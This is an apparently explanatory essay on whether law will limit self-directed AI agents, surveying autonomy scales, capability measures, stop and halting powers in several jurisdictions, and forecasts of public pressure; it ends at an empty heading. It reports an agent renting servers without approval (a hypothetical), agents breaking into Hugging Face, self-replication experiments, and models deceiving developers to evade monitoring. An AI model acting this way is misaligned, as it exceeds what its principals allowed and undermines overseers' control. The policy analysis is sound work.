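# Would the Law Limit What Self-Directed Machines May Do?

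## Self-directed action and the kinds of legal limit

A self-directed machine is a system that chooses its own steps, and sometimes its own intermediate goals, over many actions without a person approving each one. In late 2026, most such systems are AI agents, which are AI models that can act through tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Companies use them to write software, run experiments and deal with customers.

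People disagree about whether binding law will limit what self-directed machines may do, and whether the limits would hold. Some expect public alarm to bring strict law. Others expect competition between companies and between states to keep the law weak, or expect legislators to write separate rules for each field, such as weapons or cars. Still others think that only a prohibition adopted before the most capable systems exist could work. People disagree partly because "autonomous" and "limit" can each mean several things.

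### Means, intermediate goals and final goals

In a hypothetical case, a finance manager tells an agent to cut the firm's computing bill. The agent reads the invoices, finds a cloud provider that charges less, opens three accounts there, rents servers on the firm's card and moves the work to them. The bill falls, but nobody approved the accounts or the servers.

The manager chose the final goal, a lower bill. The agent chose an intermediate goal, getting cheaper servers elsewhere, which the manager might have ruled out if asked. It also chose the means: which provider to use, which forms to fill in, and in what order. An ordinary script that shuts down idle servers at midnight makes none of these choices, because a programmer wrote out every step beforehand.

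Current agents routinely choose their own means and intermediate goals, but final goals still come from people. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "solution autonomy", which the agent has, from "goal autonomy", which only the human user has. On its account, an agent breaks a high-level objective into subtasks without prompting, recruits other AI systems as assistants, and makes payments directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its staff still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that Claude remains far weaker than people at judging which goals are worth pursuing.

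An instruction like "Cut the bill" leaves the agent so much room that its intermediate goals determine most of what happens, and no user would have wanted some of the goals it may choose. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may even get around constraints that stand between it and its goal, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Autonomy without a mind

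In moral philosophy, at least since Kant, autonomy means the capacity to govern oneself by principles one recognises as binding, and this capacity is part of why people can deserve blame. Engineers use the word in a much less demanding sense. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. They acknowledge the objection that artificial agents cannot form true intentions, and use "intention" loosely for whatever starts an action.

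Legal limits depend only on self-direction in the thin sense. The unapproved servers cost the firm the same whether or not the agent experiences anything when it rents them. Legislatures have long regulated dangerous things without minds, such as boilers and aircraft, by putting duties on the people who make and run them. A parliament could require a person to approve an agent's purchases without taking a view on whether machines are conscious.

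*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the research literature and finds no standard definition of "agent". It also compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's depends on whether a system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. Lawyers have reasons to define the term more broadly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) counts any system that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each action. This includes drones, vehicles and autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention), as well as any copy that an agent makes of itself.

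### A scale of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, and researchers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. It also mentions the better-known levels of driving automation, on which regulators and industry have based their rules. Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents, each named after the role left to the user. The right-hand column applies these levels to the computing bill.

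| Level and user's role | How user and agent divide the work | The computing-bill agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs. The agent helps on request and carries out its own suggestions only after the user accepts them. | The manager compares providers. The agent summarises an invoice when asked. |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and both work. The user can edit the plan or take over the agent's work at any time. | The manager negotiates with suppliers while the agent hunts for idle servers. |
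| 3. Consultant | The agent leads over long stretches and asks for expertise and preferences. The user can comment or pause it, but may have no way to take over. | The agent drafts a plan to change provider and asks what the firm would prefer. |
| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature for a consequential act. | The agent arranges everything and waits for a yes before it rents. |
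| 5. Observer | The agent plans and does everything. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. | The agent rents the servers. The manager finds out from the log, or from the card statement. |

The agent in the example acted at level 5, though the manager quite possibly thought the firm had bought something nearer level 3. Feng and colleagues insist that the level is a design decision, separate from the model's capability, so a very capable agent that must ask before every step has low autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", which is roughly the reach of an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and little agency. A legislator can therefore regulate how often an agent must ask, or what it can use (the firm's card, say), without regulating the model's general ability.

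The scale has weaknesses. A level-4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, and the scale's designers list that as an open problem. If the developer marked payments as needing approval but forgot about free trials, the agent could sign up without approval for a trial that turned into a paid contract after thirty days. The designers' proposed test also doesn't quite match their definition. Evaluators would first run the agent with no help, then add user involvement round by round until it passed some threshold of success. They would assign the level based on how much help it needed. An agent able to finish alone would rate level 5, even if its developer intended to make it ask first.

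### What agents already do unattended

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how long a job an AI can manage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that takes a skilled person an hour. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs, and a firm would require a far higher success rate from anyone handling its money.

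*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This figure comes from one news report relying on another, so it deserves some caution. METR also tested the models' judgement, and they did much worse. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

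Equal doublings of the time horizon on METR's chart need not be equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty for the AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

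The writer Ramez Naam makes a blunter criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing far shorter jobs in real, messy work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimates that in October 2026 agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones without human intervention, up from 23% and 13% in March. The data Naam cites and these estimates measure different things, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. How much agents can do alone is uncertain, but the amount is clearly growing fast.

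People still direct the work, even where AI does much of it. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's 5 November finding that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, that human researchers remained in control, and that most of the gain came from using AI as an assistant. But METR also saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

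Self-replication is a separate and awkward problem for the law, because whoever could switch off the original can't reach a copy running on somebody else's hardware. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported experiments in which AI models tried to find poorly secured household devices, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, managed many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models completed it in tests where the researchers had removed some security obstacles. Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* adds that these stronger models needed separate computing infrastructure, and quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."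 Anthropic roughly projects that small models could reach that point by the end of 2026 if they improve at their past rate.

Earlier tests need to be interpreted with the same care. In a May 2026 experiment by Palisade Research, a model copied itself in 81% of attempts, but Live in the Future points out that the researchers had told the agents to replicate and had given them badly defended targets. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested seven leading models on the skills that self-replication requires. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that they were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for instance by working through a provider's sign-up pages, but poor at installing themselves on it and keeping access. The Institute does not claim that a model with all these skills could necessarily replicate itself. Still, the computing-bill agent does obtain computing power, which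 the tested models did well.

### Six kinds of limit

A legislature that wanted to prevent or punish what happened in the example could use six main instruments. Each puts duties on people and companies or gives powers to officials, and none puts a duty on the machine.

A ban forbids building, releasing or using a class of system altogether. If a statute outlawed agents that can acquire computing power without a person's approval, the firm could not lawfully switch its agent on, so the three accounts would never exist and the firm would not get the savings. The ban would not rely on the manager's vigilance, but it would depend heavily on how the statute defined the class, and autonomy is hard to define in a statute.

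Under a licensing rule, someone needs official permission before training, releasing or using the system. Feng and colleagues propose something close to this, an "autonomy certificate". The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and a documented case that it never exceeds a certain level of autonomy. The body would run private tests and certify a maximum level for that agent, with those tools, in that environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. The computing-bill agent might hold a level-3 certificate for reading invoices and closing idle servers, and lose it if somebody gave it the firm's card number. Because non-profits and companies could issue certificates as well as state agencies, a certificate would amount to a licence only if a statute forbade using an agent without one. The UK already has a statutory scheme for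 self-driving vehicles, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test.

A human-decision rule is narrower because it leaves the agent in use and reserves only a given decision or act for a person. If the law let only a person open accounts, the agent would do all its research, stop at the sign-up page and send the manager a request, which the manager would have to read. Feng and colleagues and Reed and colleagues both worry about rubber-stamping. The risk grows with volume, because somebody who gets forty such requests a day will probably not read the last ones carefully.

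The built-in stop duty requires a developer or user to keep a working means of interrupting the system. When the manager sees the card statement and presses the switch, the agent stops, but the rented servers keep running and incurring charges until someone who knows about the accounts closes them. If the agent had installed a copy of itself on one of those servers, a switch connected only to the original would not stop the copy.

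A halting power lets a public authority order a system stopped, suspended or withdrawn. A regulator would have little interest in one firm's surprise bill, but it might act if the same agent were sold to ten thousand firms and opened accounts for all of them. An order to the developer could suspend the agent everywhere at once. The authority must first learn of the problem, and it needs someone within its jurisdiction to receive the order.

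Under a liability rule, the agent may take any action, but a person or company may have to pay damages or be punished for the result. In the example, the question is who has to pay for the servers. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law has drafted a model law on automated contracting that covers this question. As Reed and colleagues summarise it, the user of the system is responsible for the transaction unless the other side knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. So the firm would normally pay in any state that had enacted the model law.

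Liability for harm to outsiders is harder to settle, because fault usually depends on what the defendant could foresee. Reed and colleagues cite the view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent, which would leave victims with nobody to sue. Blycha and colleagues answer that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and that after so many published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, no firm can claim it could not have foreseen this. Their argument looks right for an agent that holds a payment card and overspends, but weaker for kinds of harm nobody has yet seen. Strict liability would avoid the dispute, because it makes the responsible party pay without proof of fault.

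### Enacted, enforced, effective

Saying that the law has "imposed" a limit can mean that the limit is enacted, enforced, or effective. A limit is enacted when a legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority, has adopted a binding text. It is enforced when someone with the power to do so checks what firms are doing and acts on breaches. It is effective when machines do less of what it forbids.

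Suppose a parliament passes a law requiring a person to approve every account an agent opens. If it funds no inspectors and nobody brings a case, the limit exists in law but is not enforced. Even enforcement might not change what the agents do. Inspectors could read the logs and fine firms that cannot show approvals, but firms could then hire clerks who click "approve" two seconds after each request, and the agents would rent as many servers as before.

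A statute can also have an effect before anyone is prosecuted under it. Cloud providers, worried about disputed bills, might refuse any account that a named person has not approved, and unapproved accounts would disappear. It would still be hard to tell how much of that change the statute caused, because vendors may have been building more cautious agents anyway to spare customers surprise bills. Counting unapproved accounts before and after the law cannot separate the two causes.

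## The limits already in force

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, has counted the legal means available by the autumn of 2026 for stopping an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) covers forty "instruments", a legal term that includes statutes, treaties, standards and company codes. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, and only three of those apply to a system that is already running.

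### How Perez chose and counted

Perez included texts whose core purpose is to govern AI systems or services, mostly from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. He also included international principles, technical standards and the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that forbid certain outputs, such as deepfakes.

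A text counted if it allowed a public authority to order a system halted, required a company to halt one, or required systems to be designed so that they can be halted. Cutting off a single user did not count, because the system keeps running for everyone else. The seven that qualified are the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Korean framework acts, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. The other thirty-three either don't cover halting or cover it without legal force. For instance, OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt development of a model that reaches a certain level of danger, but provides no way to halt a model already in use.

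"Seven of forty" makes binding law look rarer than it is. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and twelve more are international texts, standards or corporate frameworks, most of which could never have bound anyone. Counting the chatbot statutes as one and leaving out those twelve gives seven of sixteen. But some of the seven barely qualify. California's Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. This is a kind of stop requirement, but it doesn't concern what a machine does unsupervised.

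Only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two Korean acts provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others suspend a service, block a flow of information or end someone's right to use the system. Perez says these laws close one channel between the system and the world but leave the system itself alone.

### The EU AI Act, step by step

The AI Act of 2024 attaches most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk fields, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices also counts. The computing-bill agent probably wouldn't count, since buying cloud services is not on the list. Suppose instead that a firm uses a recruitment agent that finds candidates, questions them by message and rejects most of them without a person approving each rejection.

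Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider (the company that puts the agent on the market under its own name) must build in a way for a person to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The deployer, the firm using the agent, appoints the overseer who may press the button. No public authority has any power over the button. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and it isn't obvious what one would be for the recruitment agent. If the overseer stops it halfway through four hundred applications, some people will have their rejections and the rest will have heard nothing.

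Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the agent and to suspend it if the deployer has reason to think that it may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. Perez objects that the deployer decides for itself whether it has reason to suspend the agent, relying on the provider's instructions and with no independent way to find the danger. The suspension also covers only that deployer's own use, so the agent continues to reject people at every other customer.

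Articles 79 to 83 give national authorities their powers. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, Article 79 requires it to make the company correct, withdraw or recall the system within fifteen working days. If the company does nothing, the authority must restrict or withdraw the system. Under Article 81, once the Commission accepts that a national measure was justified, every member state must restrict the system too. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, Article 82 requires the authority to make the company remove the danger. Article 83 covers formal failures, such as missing paperwork.

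Perez classes all of these as powers over a system's presence on the market. That seems a little too narrow because, as he acknowledges, the Act defines a recall to include disabling a system already in use. An authority could therefore get the recruitment agent switched off, but not quickly. In fifteen working days, or three weeks, an agent that sends one rejection a minute would send about 30,000.

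None of this applies to the general-purpose model that the agent runs on, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models. For these models, Article 93(1)(c) lets the European Commission request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding stop provision that applies to a general-purpose model. Article 93(1)(c) is also the only EU power that might affect the computing-bill agent, because withdrawing a model would presumably disable the agents built on it, whatever their field.

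The Commission would have to know that something was wrong, and much of what it knows will come through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to having goals changed among the possible sources of this risk. A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but it makes that judgment itself, using its own criteria. The Commission's AI Office can at least read those criteria, because signatories must send it their unredacted risk framework within five business days of confirming the framework, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh,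 2026).

The Act also exempts AI systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This exemption could matter for AI systems that help to build other AI systems. A laboratory that kept a research model entirely in-house might be able to rely on it, but one that also sold the model could hardly do so.

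### What the Omnibus postponed

Much of the AI Act does not bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, generally known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the extension covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Articles 14 and 26. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment agent, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Until December 2027, therefore, the Act does not require anyone selling a recruitment agent in the EU to fit a stop button, or any deployer to suspend an agent. National authorities have had their powers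 since August 2026, but there are few breaches for them to act on while the main duties are postponed.

The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's power over general-purpose models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it enlarged the AI Office's role in enforcement. It also added prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes them as covering AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The EU could evidently still agree on new bans while simplifying its rules, at least where the harm was concrete and nobody defended it.

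Perez counted enacted law, whether or not it applies yet. The EU's stop button and duty to suspend are on hold, which leaves two of his three ways of stopping a running system in effect in late 2026, both in Asia.

### Vietnam and Korea

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibility for stopping a system the most complete in any national text he examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The responsible state agency can also require suspension or recall when it thinks this is necessary, without waiting for the company to fail first.

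The weakness is that no one can use these powers until after a serious incident. Article 35 is more preventive, since it lets the authority have a system suspended or shut down if it finds that the system risks causing serious harm. But it applies only to systems that were already running when the law took effect, and only during their grace period for compliance, which is eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance and twelve months in other sectors. This power will therefore lapse during 2027, just as more capable agents arrive.

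Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for emergency shutdowns since 2020. The head of any central government agency may request that a developer, provider or user shut a system down to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. The agency head can make the request before any incident has occurred, regardless of the company's own view of the risk.

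The same article only allows the science minister to recommend that companies install a shutdown function, so an agency could lawfully order a company to use a function it never had to install. Perez has a different concern. Every central agency holds the power, but none is specifically responsible for using it, so he finds it hard to see how it would work in an emergency. The power would not help with the computing-bill agent anyway, because a surprise invoice does not threaten anyone's life.

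Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, added duties to manage risk and to assign people to oversee "high-impact" AI. If an investigation shows that an operator has breached these duties, the science minister may order it to stop or correct the breach. If the operator has met them, the minister has no grounds for an order, even if the system then misbehaves. The Act mentions the older emergency shutdown only once, in a provision that funds research into how to carry one out.

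### China's rules, and its document on agents

Chinese regulators can order a service to stop, and they have broader powers over services than regulators in Korea or Vietnam. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators may suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. The measures on human-like interactive services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, also require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop providing it. Fines go up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where people's lives or health suffer, which are small sums for a large technology company. Perez regards the Chinese stop provisions as tools of information control, and the 2023 measures support this view because their stop requirement applies to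 what a system publishes, not to its other actions.

The July measures may have changed behaviour without any fines. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would close their personalised agent features on the day the measures took effect. But Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that Doubao's stated reason was "product adjustment", and an industry observer they interviewed also mentioned limited commercial prospects. Some users complained about losing long-term companionship. This suggests that many of these "agents" were characters to talk to, so the episode is weak evidence about agents that rent servers.

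On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry issued a document specifically on agents that carry out tasks. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) says it covers systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the internet regulator blamed agents' high autonomy and high level of permissions for risks such as unauthorised operation. These concerns are close to those behind the computing-bill example. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the document as the first time China has systematically treated agents as something to govern in their own right, instead of as one more application of language models.

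The document's requirements are less clear. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes a tiered system in which high-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. Users are to keep the final decision over what an agent does. If all of this were binding, China would have something like a licence, a halting power and a human-decision rule for agents, at least in some sectors.

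The text probably isn't binding yet. Xinhua calls it guidelines, and its own label, in Sinocism's translation, is "implementation opinions". In China, such documents usually set goals for officials and leave enforceable rules for later. The text is also an industrial policy. Its target, according to City News Service, is 70% adoption of agents across major industries by 2027.

The follow-up so far has the same two purposes. In June China issued its first national standard for connecting agents to one another, which gives them digital identities. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that the framework is meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents. On 4 November a state research academy, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and other organisations launched a "self-discipline convention" on agents. ChinaTechNews'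 *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, which include stronger security, better internal oversight and faster deployment in traditional industries. Digital identities don't stop anything by themselves, but they could one day make a power to halt agents much easier to use, since an official could tell whose agent had opened an account.

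### Reporting without halting in the United States

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". The kind that closely fits self-directed machines is a model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Developers don't have to report this behaviour if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exception is sensible, because otherwise they would have to report every test that succeeded in eliciting deception. But lawyers could dispute when it applies. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, which may not have been "designed" to elicit deception of OpenAI as well.

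A developer in California has fifteen days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both California and New York require the developer to tell an authority within 24 hours. Other reports in New York go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers that fail to report face civil penalties.

Once the report arrives, any response is up to the recipient, who can do very little. Perez points out that neither statute confers any authority to interrupt the model, during the incident or afterwards, or ensures that the office has the technical knowledge to judge the report. An official who learned from a report that a model was disabling its developer's monitoring could not use SB 53 to have the model switched off, but would at least know that there was something to halt.

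There is no federal AI statute, and Executive Order 14409 does not create a power to halt a model. The Commerce Department nonetheless used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so in June 2026 it withdrew both models for everyone. It finished restoring access on 1 July. A government can evidently stop a model without an AI law, at least when the company cooperates. But the directive was unpublished, and Perez notes that its legal basis was never stated.

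### The United Kingdom

The UK has no comparable statute. In the October 2026 version of his article, Perez still lists it among the countries that had no binding AI statute as of July. British governments have instead asked existing regulators to oversee the use of AI in their own fields. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace this approach through several governments, which called it first "agile" and then "pro-innovation". They add that the government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models but had not done so by the time they wrote.

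The UK has field-specific law, such as the Automated Vehicles Act, and contract and consumer law apply to an agent's dealings as they would to anyone's. It also has the AI Security Institute, whose tests of self-replication skills are among the best evidence on the subject. But it has no AI-specific law that would let an official order a developer to stop because of such a test result. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development and an updated legal framework for agents, both of which would require new law.

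### Which limits legislatures have chosen

The table sorts the main provisions by the six kinds of limit.

| Kind of limit | In effect in late 2026 | Enacted, but applying later |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | EU: a list of prohibited practices, none defined by a system's autonomy | EU: two further bans on sexual material, from 2 December 2026 |
| Licence | China: security assessment and filing for generative AI services, the nearest equivalent | EU: conformity assessment of high-risk systems before sale, from December 2027 |
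| Human-decision rule | Korea: people assigned to oversee high-impact AI, without having to approve each act | EU: human oversight of high-risk systems, from December 2027. Colorado: human review of some adverse decisions on request, from January 2027 |
| Built-in stop duty | None. Korea only recommends a shutdown function | EU: the stop button, from December 2027 |
| Halting power | Vietnam and Korea: over running systems. China: over services. EU: over general-purpose models, and over other systems through the market authorities | No further power |
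| Liability rule | Fines for breaching regulatory duties, in the EU, China and Korea. California: penalties for failing to report | New York: penalties for failing to report, from January 2027 |

Legislatures have been most willing to give officials the power to halt machines, and most of these powers apply only after an incident or a proven breach. This is politically easy because such a power costs companies nothing when it passes, and officials may never use it. A requirement to build in a way to stop the machine costs companies money from the start. The EU, the only legislature in Perez's survey to have enacted such a requirement, postponed it before it took effect.

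Lawmakers have mostly avoided limits that apply before anything goes wrong. None of these laws bans a system for choosing its own steps or requires a frontier developer to get permission before training a model. The rules on human oversight also fall well short of requiring a person to make the decisions. The EU and Korea require that someone be able to watch and intervene, and Colorado's right to review comes after the decision. Kyrychenko and colleagues find that duties of human control conflict with systems meant to work alone. This may explain the restraint, since requiring a person to approve every step would remove most of the reason to buy an agent.

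The penalties likewise mostly punish a company for failing to report or for ignoring an order, and leave liability for damage to the general law of contract and negligence. Stricter limits exist in laws that cover a single field, which Perez set aside. Texas, for example, can suspend the authorisation of an unsafe driverless car.

The laws in effect impose almost no limits based on autonomy itself. Their provisions depend on the field in which a system works, the content it produces, the size of the model, or the harm it has already done. Apart from China's document on agents, which is probably not yet enforceable, they apply in much the same way whether a system seeks approval before every step or never does. The finance manager's firm could let its agent open accounts and rent servers unsupervised in any of these jurisdictions and probably not break any AI-specific rule described here.

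## The case that public alarm will bring strict limits

Some forecasters think law this permissive cannot last. They expect people to grow frightened of losing control as AI systems become more capable, and governments to respond with increasingly strict rules. They disagree about whether strict law would be good.

### The forecast

Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, made this case to effective altruists, many of whom work on preventing AI catastrophes. He thought many of them assumed an "inattentive humanity" that would ignore the danger until it was too late. In a story by Marius Hobbhahn, for example, a medical AI hacks a large cluster of computers and contacts strangers over the internet, and the public forgets it as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Barnett agreed with Stefan Schubert, who had replied that people understand oil spills and don't expect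 one to lead to many more, but would be far more frightened by a poorly understood technology that gains power every year.

Barnett's main evidence was the public reaction in 2023. President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Britain held a safety summit, and leading scientists signed a statement warning of extinction, while AI was still fairly harmless. Barnett therefore expected broad safety rules to arrive without a special push from activists, and to become stricter and wider as fear of losing control grew. He estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. For example, developers might have to test a model in a simulation or have a second model check its answers for lies.

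Some of this evidence is weaker now. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and there is still no federal AI statute, although the forecast has eight years left to run. The forecast is also about testing, and a model could pass every deception test and still power an agent that rents servers without asking. Barnett could therefore be right even if the law did not limit self-direction.

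Barnett worried more about hasty rules than about a lack of rules. He gave the example of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass copy protection even when the copying was lawful. In April 2024 he wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that his views on AI risk made him less likely to support heavy regulation.

Hashim, in *AI populism's safety problem*, is more hopeful about public anger. He suggests that using it may be the only way to get people to listen to warnings about extinction risk, though he considers the coalition behind it shaky. Dean Ball, a prominent sceptic of AI regulation who co-wrote Trump's AI Action Plan, accepts at least part of the mechanism. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic governments are more or less meant to react to the people's impulses.

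### From visible capability to law

The argument has four steps: AI's capability becomes visible, people feel it threatens their jobs and safety, politicians gain by acting, and the rules tighten as systems grow stronger.

People once had good reason to doubt that the capability would be visible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm", no event after which everyone would agree it was time to act. He had earlier pictured a small team building a dangerous AI in a basement. Barnett instead expected noticeable gains over years, and so far he has been right. Companies sell agents openly, and The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, politicians talked about OpenAI's agents as if they were characters from *Terminator 2*.

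Many Americans feel threatened by AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% of many jobs disappearing, and 33% of human extinction.

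But alarm has not risen steadily with capability. Napolitan News Service (2026) has asked registered voters several times whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. In June 2023 they split evenly, 35% to 34%. By July 2025, when the models were far more capable, "good" led 48% to 28%. In March 2026, a sample of 1,000 voters was evenly split again, at 39% each. People evidently respond to what AI does for them as well as to how powerful it is.

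Politicians have started to act on the alarm. Gavin Newsom, California's governor and a likely presidential candidate, was long reluctant to regulate AI strictly. Walters (2026) writes in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* that in November Newsom published a long report calling for oversight, and that he has since said he would call a special legislative session on AI. Walters also describes an incentive against strict regulation, since California's budget depends heavily on taxes from people the AI boom has made rich.

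Nuclear power is the usual precedent for tightening rules. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomical. The American rules also seem to have held back research worldwide, and countries that still build plants use designs from before 1970. If AI followed the same path, officials would add new duties with each stronger generation of agents and rarely remove the old ones.

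Nuclear power may be a poor comparison, though. It was never dramatically cheaper than the alternatives, so most people lost little they could notice when it was strictly regulated. An agent that does a week's work for a small fraction of a salary would have many more defenders. Cars, aircraft and computers transformed daily life, and all arrived under fairly light rules.

The argument depends most on voters rewarding politicians who limit what machines may do. The machines' capability is already visible, many people already feel threatened, and rules could well keep tightening if each new one won votes. But politicians can please worried voters in easier ways, such as holding hearings or blocking a data centre.

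### What Americans told pollsters

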